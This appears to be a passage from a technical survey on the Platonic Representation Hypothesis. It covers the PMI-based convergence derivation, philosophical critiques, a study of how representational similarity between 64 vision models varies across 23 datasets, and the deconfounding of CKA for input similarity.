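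The first term is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It is zero when two observations appear together as often as they would by chance, positive when they appear together more often, and negative when less often. Huh and colleagues also derive the result for InfoNCE, a popular loss in which the learner picks the one positive partner out of many candidates.

The last step brings in the second modality. Since observations are bijective, counting pictures, words or the events themselves gives the same co-occurrence table. With $f_X$ trained on pictures and $f_Y$ on words,

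$$\langle f_X(x_a), f_X(x_b)\rangle - c_X = K_{\text{PMI}}(z_a,z_b) = \langle f_Y(y_a), f_Y(y_b)\rangle - c_Y$$

The two kernels differ by at most a constant. Centring removes this constant, so linear CKA would be exactly 1. The distances also match, because the constant cancels in $\lVert f(x_a)-f(x_b)\rVert^2 = K_{aa}+K_{bb}-2K_{ab}$. If the vectors are scaled to length 1, as in the WIT-1024 experiment, the neighbour rankings can depend on the constant again.

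This convergence would hold on every probe dataset, because two tables that match on all events also match on any subset of them. In real networks, a similarity score that changes with the choice of items is therefore a sign that at least one assumption has failed.

### A table with three events

Take an archive in which only three things happen: a horse, a field and a road. Of every 100 pairs of nearby events, counted in both orders, the numbers are:

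| | Horse | Field | Road | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Horse** | 6 | 10 | 4 | 20 |
| **Field** | 10 | 22 | 8 | 40 |
| **Road** | 4 | 8 | 28 | 40 |

By chance, horse and field would make up $0.2 \times 0.4 = 8\%$ of the pairs. They make up 10%, so their PMI is $\log(0.10/0.08) = 0.22$, using natural logarithms. Horse and road make up 4% instead of 8%, which gives $\log 0.5 = -0.69$. The full table is:

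| PMI | Horse | Field | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Horse** | 0.41 | 0.22 | −0.69 |
| **Field** | 0.22 | 0.32 | −0.69 |
| **Road** | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0.56 |

The squared distance is 0.28 from horse to field and 2.35 from horse to road. An ideal learner trained on pictures places horse closer to field than to road, and so does one trained on captions, provided that each event has its own word.

No set of vectors has exactly these inner products, because some combination of the vectors would need a negative squared length. Adding 0.15 to every entry makes an exact fit possible here. With the simpler of the two losses, though, the constant depends on the share of positive pairs, which would have to be about 54% or more to make the constant large enough. Huh and colleagues prove that a suitable constant exists if the world is smooth enough. Their condition is quite restrictive, since it covers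 only worlds in which no two different events appear together more often than chance. The example of the horse and the field shows that the condition isn't necessary. Huh and colleagues also point out that convergence doesn't require an exact fit.

Suppose a second archive comes from a city with mounted police. Horses, fields and roads are exactly as common as before, but the horse appears 10 times with the road and 4 times with the field, and the other counts for field and road swap in the same way. The horse's nearest neighbour is now the road. For two perfect learners, one for each archive, no event has the same nearest neighbour in both, so the neighbour score with $k=1$ is 0. Linear CKA is 0.36.

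Pointwise mutual information (PMI) depends on how often things appear together in the training data, so two learners trained on differently collected data have different targets and can both learn them correctly. For two networks to converge on the same representation, their datasets need matching co-occurrence statistics, which is a stronger requirement than being about the same world.

### Colours in pixels and in words

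Huh and colleagues illustrate the derivation with colour. They sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels at most 4 pixels apart from CIFAR-10 photographs and counted how often each pair of colours occurred together. From these counts they computed the PMI of each pair of colours, treating a low PMI as a large distance. They then used multidimensional scaling to place the colours in three dimensions so that the distances between them matched the PMI-based distances as closely as possible.

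For language, they took 20 colour words from a study in which 51 people named the colours on a chart. They put each word into three short sentences such as "This color is red" and averaged the resulting vectors. They did this separately with RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in missing words, and SimCSE, a contrastive version of it. They placed these colours in three dimensions too.

After rotation, scaling and flipping, all three arrangements looked roughly like CIELAB, a colour space designed so that pairs of colours the same distance apart look equally different to people. RoBERTa isn't a contrastive learner, so its result suggests that the effect extends beyond the learners in the derivation.

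Colour is an easy case. Surfaces in photographs shade gradually, so neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, and counting which colours appear together would recover much of the colour space almost automatically. That space also has only three dimensions, which limits how much two versions of it can differ, and Huh and colleagues give no similarity score for the match. The same result for animals or furniture would be more surprising.

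### Where the derivation stops

Real captions lose information. Suppose the captions in the countryside archive use the word "outdoors" for both field and road. The counts for those two events merge, and the language learner gives them the same vector, at a squared distance of 0.70 from the horse. The vision learner keeps field and road far apart, at 2.26. More data won't remove this mismatch, because the captions use the same word for both.

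Huh and colleagues concede that information that exists in only one modality is a further obstacle to convergence. In Ziyin and Chuang's model, features unique to one network's data break the alignment unless the labels depend only on features the two datasets share.

Randomness alone may be a less serious problem. A horse looks different in every photograph, but if each photograph still identifies its event and varies independently of the others, the extra probabilities cancel in the PMI of two different photographs. The problem arises when the same picture could have come from several events.

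The derivation also doesn't cover how a network generalises to new items. Every event in it recurs often enough to have a frequency, but most photographs in a probe dataset are new to the network. How the network represents a new photograph depends on how it generalises.

Most of the networks in the cross-modal experiment aren't contrastive learners either. CLIP is, but its positive pairs are images and their captions, not events close in time. Huh and colleagues cite theoretical and empirical work suggesting that predictive learners also learn co-occurrence, so something similar plausibly holds for them. But the exact result doesn't apply to the networks that produced the 0.16 score.

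### Resemblance, shared statistics and reality

The hypothesis claims that networks resemble each other, that they share a statistical model of their data, and that this model is a model of reality. The derivation explains why a shared model of the data might cause the resemblance. The claim about reality follows from the assumption that every observation matches exactly one event, which makes a model of the observations also a model of the events. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to.

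Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, split the hypothesis into five theses: that networks share a common structure, that this shared structure is growing, that it is accurate about the world, that its accuracy is growing, and that it represents the fundamental structure of reality. The other four theses depend on the first, but the shared structure could become more accurate without growing. Ramidi and Scharp accept the first thesis, reject the last and take no position on the rest.

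One objection to this argument is that many words and pictures aren't observations of anything. "Dragon" sits near "serpent" and "monster" in English, its Portuguese counterpart sits near "serpente" and "monstro", and pictures of dragons sit near pictures of serpents and monsters. The two languages and the pictures share this structure even though there are no real dragons for it to reflect.

They also argue that a shared category need not be a fundamental one. If someone puts one hand in warm water and the other in cold, then both in water at room temperature, the water will feel cold to the first hand and hot to the second. The words "hot" and "cold" may therefore describe our way of sensing more than the water. They add Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", for things that are green and observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before it. Someone who started from "grue"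 and its counterpart "bleen" would need an equally awkward definition of "green". Our everyday categories could be just as contrived relative to fundamental reality, and agreement between networks wouldn't reveal it.

These arguments work well against the thesis about fundamental reality, but Huh and colleagues never state that thesis outright. Ramidi and Scharp infer it from the allegory of the cave. Defenders can take a more modest position from a footnote in the 2024 paper. In that position, an event can be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning, and the joint distribution of those indices can itself be the Platonic reality. Dragons are then not a problem, because drawing or writing about one is an event like any other, but "reality" now includes people's habits of drawing, writing and taking photographs.

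That is close to the explanation Ramidi and Scharp prefer. Words such as "mountain", "trail" and "camping" appear together because people experience the things together, and the things appear together in photographs for the same reason. On their account, networks share the structure of the world as humans experience and record it. Ordinary cameras capture only the light that human eyes can see, and audio formats suit human ears. Both sides appeal to co-occurrence, but they still disagree about how much of it comes from the people who made the data.

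Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object to the word "representation". They start from a problem the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, and also when they see a horse in poor light. Correlation alone can't determine whether the state represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, or represents "dog or badly lit horse" and is always right. Similarity scores have the same limitation, since they also rise when two models make the same mistake.

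Landau and Keren think that an internal state's content depends on its function, meaning what the rest of the system uses it for. In older versions of this view, functions come from evolution, which would exclude neural networks. Landau and Keren prefer Nicholas Shea's version, in which learning can also create functions. To show that networks represent reality, researchers would have to identify which internal states carry content, how other parts of the network use them, and how they contribute to success and failure on a task. Landau and Keren leave room for the weaker claim that networks may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations.

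They also cite Gröger and colleagues' finding that many alignment effects disappear after correction for chance, but this supports them less than they suggest. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the scaling trends largely disappear for global scores such as CKA but remain clear for neighbour scores, the kind used in the 2024 results.

The derivation gives defenders a partial answer to Fodor's problem. Training gives a contrastive learner's inner products the function of telling positive pairs from negative ones, and they are wrong to the extent that they depart from the PMI. This is roughly the kind of standard of error that Shea's theory requires. By this standard, though, the inner products are about co-occurrence in the training data, not about dogs or horses, so the answer supports the claim about shared statistics but not the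 one about reality.

Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, question whether there is a single best representation to converge on. An Umwelt is the part of the world that an organism can sense and has a use for. A bee, for example, sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers but not red, which makes its vision different from ours but not inferior. They argue that systems align to the extent that they share constraints such as senses, goals and training data, and that current networks align because people took the photographs, named the categories and designed the architectures. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) similarly attributes the agreement that remains between trained language models to shared architecture and data statistics.

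Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that perform well on many tasks, which weakens the bee as a counterexample. Bosch and colleagues expect differences to remain even with more capacity and data, but acknowledge that this is open to debate. They propose comparing networks whose data, architectures and objectives differ much more than they do now.

Ramidi and Scharp suggest testing the claim about reality more directly by building a simulated world, generating images, sounds and text from it, and training separate networks on each. Researchers would know the world's true structure, so they could compare each network with that structure instead of only with the other networks.

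## Sixty-four vision models compared on 23 image datasets

Similarity scores between real networks can change with the probe dataset. Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024) compared 64 vision models on 23 image datasets to measure how well the scores on one dataset predict the scores on another. Their paper, *Training objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, appeared at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning as *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*.

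### The models and the images

Thirty of the 64 models are supervised classifiers, ranging from older convolutional networks such as VGG16 to large vision transformers. Twenty are self-supervised, including versions of DINO, masked autoencoders, an older model trained to solve jigsaw puzzles cut from an image, and another trained to recognise how far an image had been rotated. The other 14 are image-text models, mostly versions of CLIP. The smallest model has about 12 million parameters (trainable numbers) and the largest 1.4 billion.

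The datasets fall into four categories:

| Category | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Natural, multi-domain | ImageNet-1k, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-101, STL-10, Pascal VOC 2007, Country211, Entity-30, Living-17, NonLiving-26 |
| Natural, single-domain | Cars, Aircraft, Flowers, Pets, traffic signs (GTSRB), house numbers (SVHN) |
| Specialised | Eye scans (Diabetic Retinopathy), tissue slides (PatchCamelyon), satellite images (EuroSAT), aerial images (RESISC45) |
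| Structured | Facial expressions (FER2013), scenes from a 3D virtual environment (DMLab), textures (DTD) |

The categories come from VTAB, the benchmark that Huh and colleagues used to measure capability, except that Ciernik and colleagues split the natural images into multi-domain and single-domain datasets. Multi-domain datasets mix many kinds of thing, such as boats, dogs and chairs, while single-domain datasets contain varieties of one kind, such as breeds of pet. Entity-30, Living-17 and NonLiving-26 are subsets of ImageNet with coarser labels.

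For each dataset, Ciernik and colleagues took up to 10,000 images from the training split and ran them through every model. They scaled the resulting vectors to length 1 and computed linear CKA for every pair of models. Sixty-four models make $64 \times 63 / 2 = 2{,}016$ pairs, so the 23 datasets give 46,368 scores.

### Similarity consistency

Let $s_A$ be the list of scores on dataset $A$, with one entry $s_{A,p}$ for each model pair $p$, and let $s_B$ be the list for the same pairs on dataset $B$. The similarity consistency of the two datasets is the Pearson correlation between the lists:

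$$\rho(A,B) = \frac{\sum_p (s_{A,p}-\bar{s}_A)(s_{B,p}-\bar{s}_B)}{\sqrt{\sum_p (s_{A,p}-\bar{s}_A)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_p (s_{B,p}-\bar{s}_B)^2}}$$

Here $\bar{s}_A$ and $\bar{s}_B$ are the average scores on each dataset. The 23 datasets form 253 pairs, so the study has 253 of these correlations for the full set of models. Ciernik and colleagues also computed them for smaller sets of model pairs, such as the 190 pairs of self-supervised models or the 420 pairs that combine an image-text model with a supervised one.

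Suppose there are only three model pairs, with these CKA scores:

| Model pair | Dataset A | Dataset B | Dataset C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.35 |

Every score on B is half the score on A plus 0.15, so the two sets of scores correlate at exactly 1. Yet the first pair scores 0.9 on A, which most researchers would call very similar, and only a moderate 0.6 on B.

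Subtracting each dataset's average leaves scores of 0.333, −0.067 and −0.267 on A, and −0.05, 0.15 and −0.10 on C. Multiplying them pair by pair gives −0.0167, −0.0100 and 0.0267, which add up to 0. The correlation between A and C is therefore 0, and a straight line fitted to the scores on A would not help predict those on C.

Datasets A and C partly agree on the order of the pairs even though their Pearson correlation is 0. The third pair is the least alike on both, and only the first and second change places, so Spearman's rank correlation would be 0.5. With 2,016 pairs the two correlations will usually be closer, but similarity consistency still measures how well a straight line fits, and only roughly measures whether the order stays the same.

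### Rankings carry over better than scores

The consistency averaged 0.756 over the 253 pairs of datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.124. For a typical pair, a straight-line prediction from one set of scores accounts for about 57% (0.756²) of the variation in the other.

Similarity scores varied considerably across datasets. Image-text models were most similar to one another on natural images, while a group of self-supervised models were most similar on satellite images and tissue slides. Another group, mostly supervised models, had high similarity on Pets but low similarity on ImageNet-1k. Testing those supervised models only on Pets would have suggested that they represent images in much the same way.

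The paper describes the relative ordering of model pairs as "largely consistent" across datasets, but concludes that pairwise similarities "rarely transfer" between datasets. These statements are compatible if the second refers to the values of the scores. Datasets A and B in the example order the pairs identically, but the value 0.9 doesn't transfer. Researchers can often learn from one dataset which of two model pairs is more alike, but if they report a CKA of 0.7, they have to say which images it came from. "Rarely" still seems too strong for a study with an average correlation of 0.756, because a reader could easily take it to mean that the rankings don't transfer either.

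Similarity varied most across datasets for model pairs with a middling average, and least for pairs with a very high or very low average. Part of this is unavoidable, since a pair that averages 0.98 on a scale ending at 1 can't vary much. Ciernik and colleagues therefore stretched the upper end of the scale with arccosine and tangent transformations. The pattern became more pronounced, so the scale's upper limit probably isn't the whole explanation.

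The average of 0.756 also depends on which datasets the benchmark includes. Sixteen of the 23 consist of natural images, and four of those draw on ImageNet. A collection with more medical scans would probably have given a lower average. The datasets also differ in size, which can affect CKA. In addition, linear CKA doesn't correct for how similar the images themselves already are to one another.

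### Differences between groups of models

Self-supervised models had the most consistent similarities across datasets. Their scores against each other kept nearly the same pattern, and their scores against supervised and image-text models were also comparatively stable. Supervised models were less consistent, and similarities between image-text and supervised models were the least consistent.

Image-text models were the most alike, regardless of their architecture or training data. Self-supervised models were less alike, but their relative similarities were more consistent across datasets, so pairs that were relatively close on one dataset tended to be relatively close on others.

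Architecture made little difference. Convolutional networks were about as consistent as transformers, and comparisons between the two types were slightly less consistent than comparisons within either. Model size mattered a little more. Consistency was higher between models of similar size than between, for example, the smallest and the largest.

Group averages can hide differences in the makeup of each group, so Ciernik and colleagues repeated the comparison with six single models, which they call anchors. Three are ResNet-50 models, one trained with an image-text objective, one with a self-supervised objective (SimCLR) and one as an ordinary classifier. The other three are large vision transformers trained with the same three types of objective. The researchers measured each anchor's similarity to every model in a group and checked how well those scores correlated across datasets.

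The self-supervised group had the highest median correlation and the least variation for all six anchors. Under linear CKA, even the ResNet-50 classifier had more consistent similarities to self-supervised models than to other supervised models. The result therefore doesn't depend on an imbalance of architectures or sizes among the 64 models.

Most of this result also holds under other similarity scores. With RSA, the differences between the three types of objective followed the same pattern as with linear CKA. To measure local similarity, Ciernik and colleagues used CKA with a radial basis function kernel. They chose a narrow bandwidth of $\sigma = 0.2$ because consistency at $\sigma = 0.4$ was closely related to consistency under linear CKA, and so probably still reflected global structure. The narrow kernel needed 30,000 images to give stable scores.

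The training objective was again a main influence under the narrow kernel, but two comparisons reversed. Supervised models became more consistent with each other than image-text models were, and models trained on ImageNet-21k, which has over 21,000 classes, became more consistent than those trained on ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000. The proposed explanation is that distinguishing so many classes forces a model to represent fine detail, which matters most for local similarity.

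"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (2024) based its main results on a mutual nearest-neighbour score, which is not among these scores. It could be more or less consistent than CKA across the same 23 datasets.

### Aircraft, medical images and other exceptions

Two datasets from the same category usually agreed better than two from different categories. The natural multi-domain datasets agreed especially well with each other, and less well with the specialised ones.

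The Aircraft dataset, the eye scans and the tissue slides had low consistency with almost all the other datasets. ImageNet-1k was a milder exception. Among the multi-domain datasets, its consistency was lowest with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, although all three contain photographs of everyday objects and animals. This matters because ImageNet is often used to compare vision models.

The exceptions differed between groups of models. For self-supervised models, only Aircraft was a clear exception. When an image-text model was paired with a supervised model, consistency was relatively high between multi-domain datasets and lower between a multi-domain and a single-domain dataset. Pascal VOC 2007 contains a variety of objects but behaved like a single-domain dataset when compared with ImageNet. Its images in this benchmark are tightly cropped around one object, and Ciernik and colleagues suspect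 the missing background is the reason.

The similarities of image-text and supervised models were less consistent, with a larger spread, among natural datasets than among specialised and structured ones, although one might expect unfamiliar images to cause more inconsistency. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that on natural images a supervised model relies on features tied to its class labels and an image-text model on features tied to language. On tissue slides neither kind of feature helps much, so both models may rely on more general ones. This is plausible, but the larger spread may have a simpler explanation, because the natural datasets include both multi-domain and single-domain sets, and these models behave differently on the two.

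How common an item is in the training data may also matter. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* examined this for English words, whose frequency is easy to measure. Language models and text-embedding models shared more nearest neighbours for common words than for rare ones. Noise in the vectors seemed to be proportional to $1/\sqrt{f}$, where $f$ is a word's frequency, which is also how sampling error usually shrinks with more data. If the same holds for images, models would have noisier representations of eye scans than of dogs, and a ranking of model pairs on eye scans would depend more on that noise. Checking this for the 64 models would require knowing how often such images occur in their training data.

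### How much the training objective explains

The preprint calls the objective "the most crucial factor" for consistency, while the abstract of the conference version calls it "a crucial factor". The second wording fits the evidence better, because the objective and the training data overlap heavily in this collection. The list of models gives these counts:

| Objective | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k | Hundreds of millions of images | Billions of images |
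|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 21 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-supervised | 16 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Image-text | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Image-text and supervised models, the pairing with the lowest consistency, always differ in both objective and type of training data, so grouping the models can't show which factor is responsible. Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge this overlap but argue that training data matters less, because models trained on ImageNet-1k with varied objectives don't show the same low consistency with image-text models as those trained on ImageNet-21k. But 16 of the 37 ImageNet-1k models are self-supervised, so this comparison also mixes the two factors.

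A difference between the supervised and self-supervised models is more likely to come from the training objective. Most models in both groups learned from the same ImageNet-1k photographs, and only the supervised ones used the labels. Two of the anchors, SimCLR and the ResNet-50 classifier, also share an architecture.

A smaller experiment held the objective fixed and changed the training images. Ciernik and colleagues compared two versions of four classifier architectures (AlexNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161), one trained on ImageNet-1k and the other on Places365, a collection of scenes. The similarities between the Places365 models were more consistent across the 23 datasets than those between the ImageNet models. Four models make only six pairs, so each correlation is based on six points and could easily be far off. Still, the result suggests that training images affect consistency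 when nothing else changes, a conclusion Ciernik and colleagues accept. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that the similarity scores themselves, measured with CKA, rise as two models' training sets overlap more.

Ciernik and colleagues also point out that the vectors from self-supervised models may come from layers further from the training task than those from the other two types. Training compares an image-text model's output vector directly with captions, and a classifier's penultimate layer is almost as close to its task. SimCLR and similar methods add several more layers on top during training and discard them afterwards. This greater distance from the objective could partly explain the high consistency of self-supervised models. Comparing earlier layers of the classifiers with the same self-supervised layers would test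 this.

A statistical effect may contribute as well. Correlations tend to be lower when the quantities being compared cover a narrow range. Suppose that a pair's score on dataset B is its score on A plus some random change with standard deviation $\sigma_e$, and that the scores on A have standard deviation $\sigma_A$. Then

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_A}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

With $\sigma_e = 0.1$, a group whose similarities are widely spread ($\sigma_A = 0.2$) has a consistency of 0.89, while a group whose similarities are close together ($\sigma_A = 0.05$) has a consistency of 0.45, although the scores change by the same amount in both. Image-text models are like the second group, because their similarities are clustered together at generally high values. Self-supervised models were trained on very different tasks, from solving jigsaw puzzles to matching views, and Ciernik and colleagues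 mention this variety as another possible reason for their consistency. Reporting the typical change in each pair's score next to the correlation would separate the effect of score changes from the effect of spread.

Their preferred explanation is that supervised and image-text models learn semantic categories and fit their features to them. Those features work less well on datasets without those categories, so the models' similarities shift. Self-supervised vision models have no explicit categories and may develop more flexible features. This explanation accounts for the drop between multi-domain and single-domain datasets, but none of the experiments varies the training categories while holding everything else fixed.

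*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025), from another group, reports a conflicting result. It grouped vision models by their similarity on ImageNet and repeated the analysis on other image datasets. In one of these comparisons, the supervised models formed the same clusters as before, while the clusters of self-supervised models changed. Unlike the 23-dataset comparison, it used clustering and combined several similarity scores, and a small change in scores can move a model from one cluster to another. Its datasets (ImageNet, Ecoset, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) also cover a much narrower range than the 23. The result doesn't overturn the finding about self-supervised models, but it is a reason not to assume their similarities are stable under every method of comparison.

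Later papers have cited the study for different claims. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) accurately cites it as showing that the objective affects how well similarities generalise across datasets. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* cites it as showing that models with similar objectives are more alike. This is true of the image-text models, but the study's main result is about whether the pattern of similarities stays the same across datasets, which it can do even when the models differ greatly.

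### Similarity and gaps in accuracy

The hypothesis links similarity to performance, so Ciernik and colleagues also compared each pair's CKA with the absolute difference in the two models' accuracy, $|a_i - a_j|$. They measured accuracy on each dataset by training a linear classifier on each model's representations and averaging the results over three random seeds. If similar models perform similarly, CKA and the accuracy difference should be negatively correlated.

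On most natural single-domain datasets, such as Flowers and Pets, the correlation was strongly negative. It was also strong on the structured datasets, but there were only three of these, so it is hard to generalise. On the specialised datasets it was weak or absent. ImageNet-1k had the weakest negative correlation of all, and many pairs of models had high accuracy on it despite low similarity.

The proposed explanation is that a classifier can often recognise objects in a varied dataset from their surroundings, such as a boat from the water around it. Several sets of features may then work equally well, and two good models can rely on different ones. Fewer features help to distinguish 102 kinds of flower, because the backgrounds are much the same, so the models that succeed probably use similar details of the petals and leaves.

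The division between single-domain and multi-domain datasets isn't clean. The house-number dataset was an exception among the single-domain ones, and the correlations for the two groups overlap. CIFAR-100 differed substantially from ImageNet-1k, although both are multi-domain. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that the amount of usable background matters more than the number of domains. Pascal VOC has tight crops, the CIFAR images are too small to show much background, and the backgrounds in Caltech-101 look cleaner than those in ImageNet. They did not measure any of this, so their explanation is still a reasonable guess made after seeing the results.

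ImageNet-1k is also unusual because 37 of the 64 models were trained on it. The probe images came from its training split, so the experiment measures these models' similarity on photographs they had already trained on. The models may have learned features that work particularly well on those photographs, and different models could perform well using different features.

Huh and colleagues claim that strong models are alike, while weak models differ from strong ones and from each other. The accuracy gap doesn't fully capture this claim, because two weak models can have a gap of zero and still be very different. For example, suppose two models have an accuracy of 90% and two have 50%. If the strong pair has a CKA of 0.8 and the other five pairs have 0.3, the pattern is exactly what the hypothesis would predict. Yet the correlation between CKA and the accuracy gap is only −0.63, because the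 weak pair has a gap of zero but low similarity. With more weak models, the correlation could be even weaker. A weak correlation alone is therefore poor evidence against the hypothesis.

The accurate but dissimilar pairs on ImageNet-1k are better evidence. Under linear CKA, they rule out the claim that all strong models are alike on every dataset. But the trend reported in 2024 was itself very weak under CKA, and two models with quite different kernels on ImageNet could still place the same photographs closest to each other.

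### Consistency, convergence and the trend with performance

In its summary for general readers, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* suggests that models whose similarities differ across datasets probably lack a shared understanding of the world. This is right for the scores themselves, at least if a shared understanding means a shared kernel, because two models with a CKA of 0.9 on one dataset and 0.4 on another can't have the same kernel on the second.

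The argument doesn't work for similarity consistency. Suppose three pairs of models score (0.98, 0.97, 0.99) on one dataset and (0.99, 0.98, 0.97) on another. Their consistency is −0.5, although every pair is almost perfectly aligned on both datasets. If all the models had converged completely, every score would be 1 and the correlation would be undefined. Conversely, a set of models could have low similarities that keep the same order on all 23 datasets, which would give perfect consistency without convergence. High consistency means that researchers can trust a comparison between model pairs, but it doesn't show whether the models are becoming more alike.

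The hypothesis predicts that similarity rises with capability. Ciernik and colleagues did not plot that trend for each of their datasets. They conclude that whether the hypothesis holds "depends on the specific nature of a dataset", but their evidence comes from accuracy gaps, which don't measure the trend. A direct test would sort the 64 models by general capability, as Huh and colleagues did with VTAB, and then compare the strong models' average similarity with the weak models' on each of the 23 datasets. The shifts in raw scores suggest that the size of the trend would vary, but we can't tell from them whether it would ever disappear or reverse.

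Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on images and text in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* They compared 21 generative language models with DINOv3, a self-supervised vision model, on several sets of captioned images. They scored 1,024 image-caption pairs from each set in much the same way as Huh and colleagues had scored WIT-1024. They measured capability by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

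| Image-caption dataset | Correlation between MMLU accuracy and alignment | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|
| DOCCI (long, detailed captions by people) | 0.66 | 0.001 |
| WIT (short, noisy Wikipedia captions) | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| CC3M (short, machine-written captions) | 0.26 | 0.25 |

The trend is positive on all three datasets, but on CC3M it is too weak to distinguish from no trend. With the same models, score and measure of capability, support for the hypothesis can range from fairly strong to almost none, depending on the probe dataset. Both the images and the captions differ between the datasets, so these figures don't show which is responsible.

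With only 21 models, each correlation is also quite uncertain. The approximate 95% interval is 0.32 to 0.85 for DOCCI and −0.19 to 0.62 for CC3M. The intervals overlap, and the true difference between the datasets could be much smaller than the one in the table.

The correlation also depends on the capability test. On DOCCI, alignment correlated at 0.73 with accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, but not significantly with accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems that Huh and colleagues had also used. Herbst and colleagues suggest that MMLU and ARC require knowledge about the world that images also contain, while GSM8K mainly tests mathematical reasoning.

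## Similarity that comes from the choice of stimuli

The comparison of 23 datasets showed that similarity scores change with the images, but it did not show which properties of the images cause the change. Other researchers have looked for causes by deliberately altering the images or the networks. Some obtained high scores between networks that had learned nothing in common, and others obtained different kernel matrices from networks that do the same job equally well.

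### Images that already resemble each other

Two photographs of ships on open water resemble each other before any network processes them, because both are mostly blue, while a photograph of a frog on leaves looks different from both. Similar inputs tend to produce similar activations in the first few layers, so even a network with random weights will usually place the two ships closer to each other than to the frog. A second random network will usually do the same, so the two networks' representations will appear similar.

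Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) measured how large this effect can be in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They ran 20 CIFAR-10 images through the first layer of two random networks, made by adding heavy noise to every weight of a trained ResNet-18. Linear CKA between the two was 0.99. It was only 0.95 between the trained network and a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, even though those two should share many low-level features. Twenty images is a very small probe dataset for a layer this wide, which can also push CKA up. Still, a score of 0.95 is poor evidence that two networks learned similar features if two random networks score higher.

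Their remedy is a regression. Let $K^0$ be the kernel matrix of the raw inputs, computed from pixels instead of activations. For a network with kernel matrix $K$, find the multiple of $K^0$ that fits $K$ best, and subtract it:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K^0_{ij}K_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (K^0_{ij})^2}, \qquad dK = K - \hat{\alpha}K^0$$

They do this for both networks and then compare what is left. For CKA, the remainder may no longer be a valid kernel matrix, so they remove its negative eigenvalues and rescale it. For RSA, they start from tables of squared distances and can skip that step.

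Suppose that two centred kernel matrices are $3K^0 + E_1$ and $3K^0 + E_2$, where $K^0$, $E_1$ and $E_2$ have equal norms and are mutually orthogonal as vectors. Their CKA is $9/10$, all of it due to the shared term $3K^0$, which comes from the inputs. Subtracting that term leaves $E_1$ and $E_2$, whose cosine similarity is 0. With the real networks, the correction lowered the score of the random pair from 0.99 to 0.43 and that of the trained pair from 0.95 to 0.72. The trained pair now scores higher, as expected, although 0.43 is still high for two random networks.

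### How well the correction works

In a larger test, Cui and colleagues used 50 pairs of random ResNets to find the range of scores that can arise without training. They then compared a ResNet trained on ImageNet with 50 ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and counted how many of these pairs scored above that range. Cui and colleagues list the shares for each block of two or three layers in the preprint:

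| Block | CKA | Corrected CKA | RSA | Corrected RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 18% | 100% |
| 2 | 94% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 to 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The correction makes a big difference in the first half of the network but none in the second. In the last three blocks, the trained pairs scored well below the random ones even after correction. Cui and colleagues suggest this is because ImageNet and CIFAR-10 contain different classes, so the networks' high-level features really are different. They also tried subtracting the previous layer's table instead of the input's. This helped RSA more than CKA, but it discards whatever the earlier layers contributed. These problems limit what we can learn about the Platonic hypothesis from the correction, because much of the evidence, including most of the 23-dataset study,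 comes from late layers.

In another experiment, Cui and colleagues made six copies of a trained ResNet-18 with increasing amounts of noise in the weights, so they knew the correct order of similarity to the original in advance. They then counted how often a copy scored as significantly closer to the original than the next noisier one. CKA gave the right answer 65% of the time when the probe datasets were different samples of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but only 18% of the time when they were 19 corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, with changes such as blur or altered contrast. The correction raised these figures to 80% and 29%. With or without the correction, CKA was therefore much less reliable across different kinds of images than across samples of the same kind.

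Something similar happened with text when Cui and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model trained on more English than any other language, separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian sentences. They used CKA to compare each fine-tuned model with the original on sentences in the fine-tuning language. The rank correlation between CKA and how close each language's sentences were to the English ones was weakly negative (−0.23), although one would expect the Russian version to end up furthest from the original. The Russian sentences happened to get similar representations from both models. After correction, the rank correlation was 0.72.

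The correction did much less to strengthen the link between similarity and behaviour. Among 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the rank correlation between dissimilarity and the gap in accuracy on corrupted images only from 0.139 to 0.145. So the corrected score is hardly better than the original at predicting how a network will behave on unfamiliar images.

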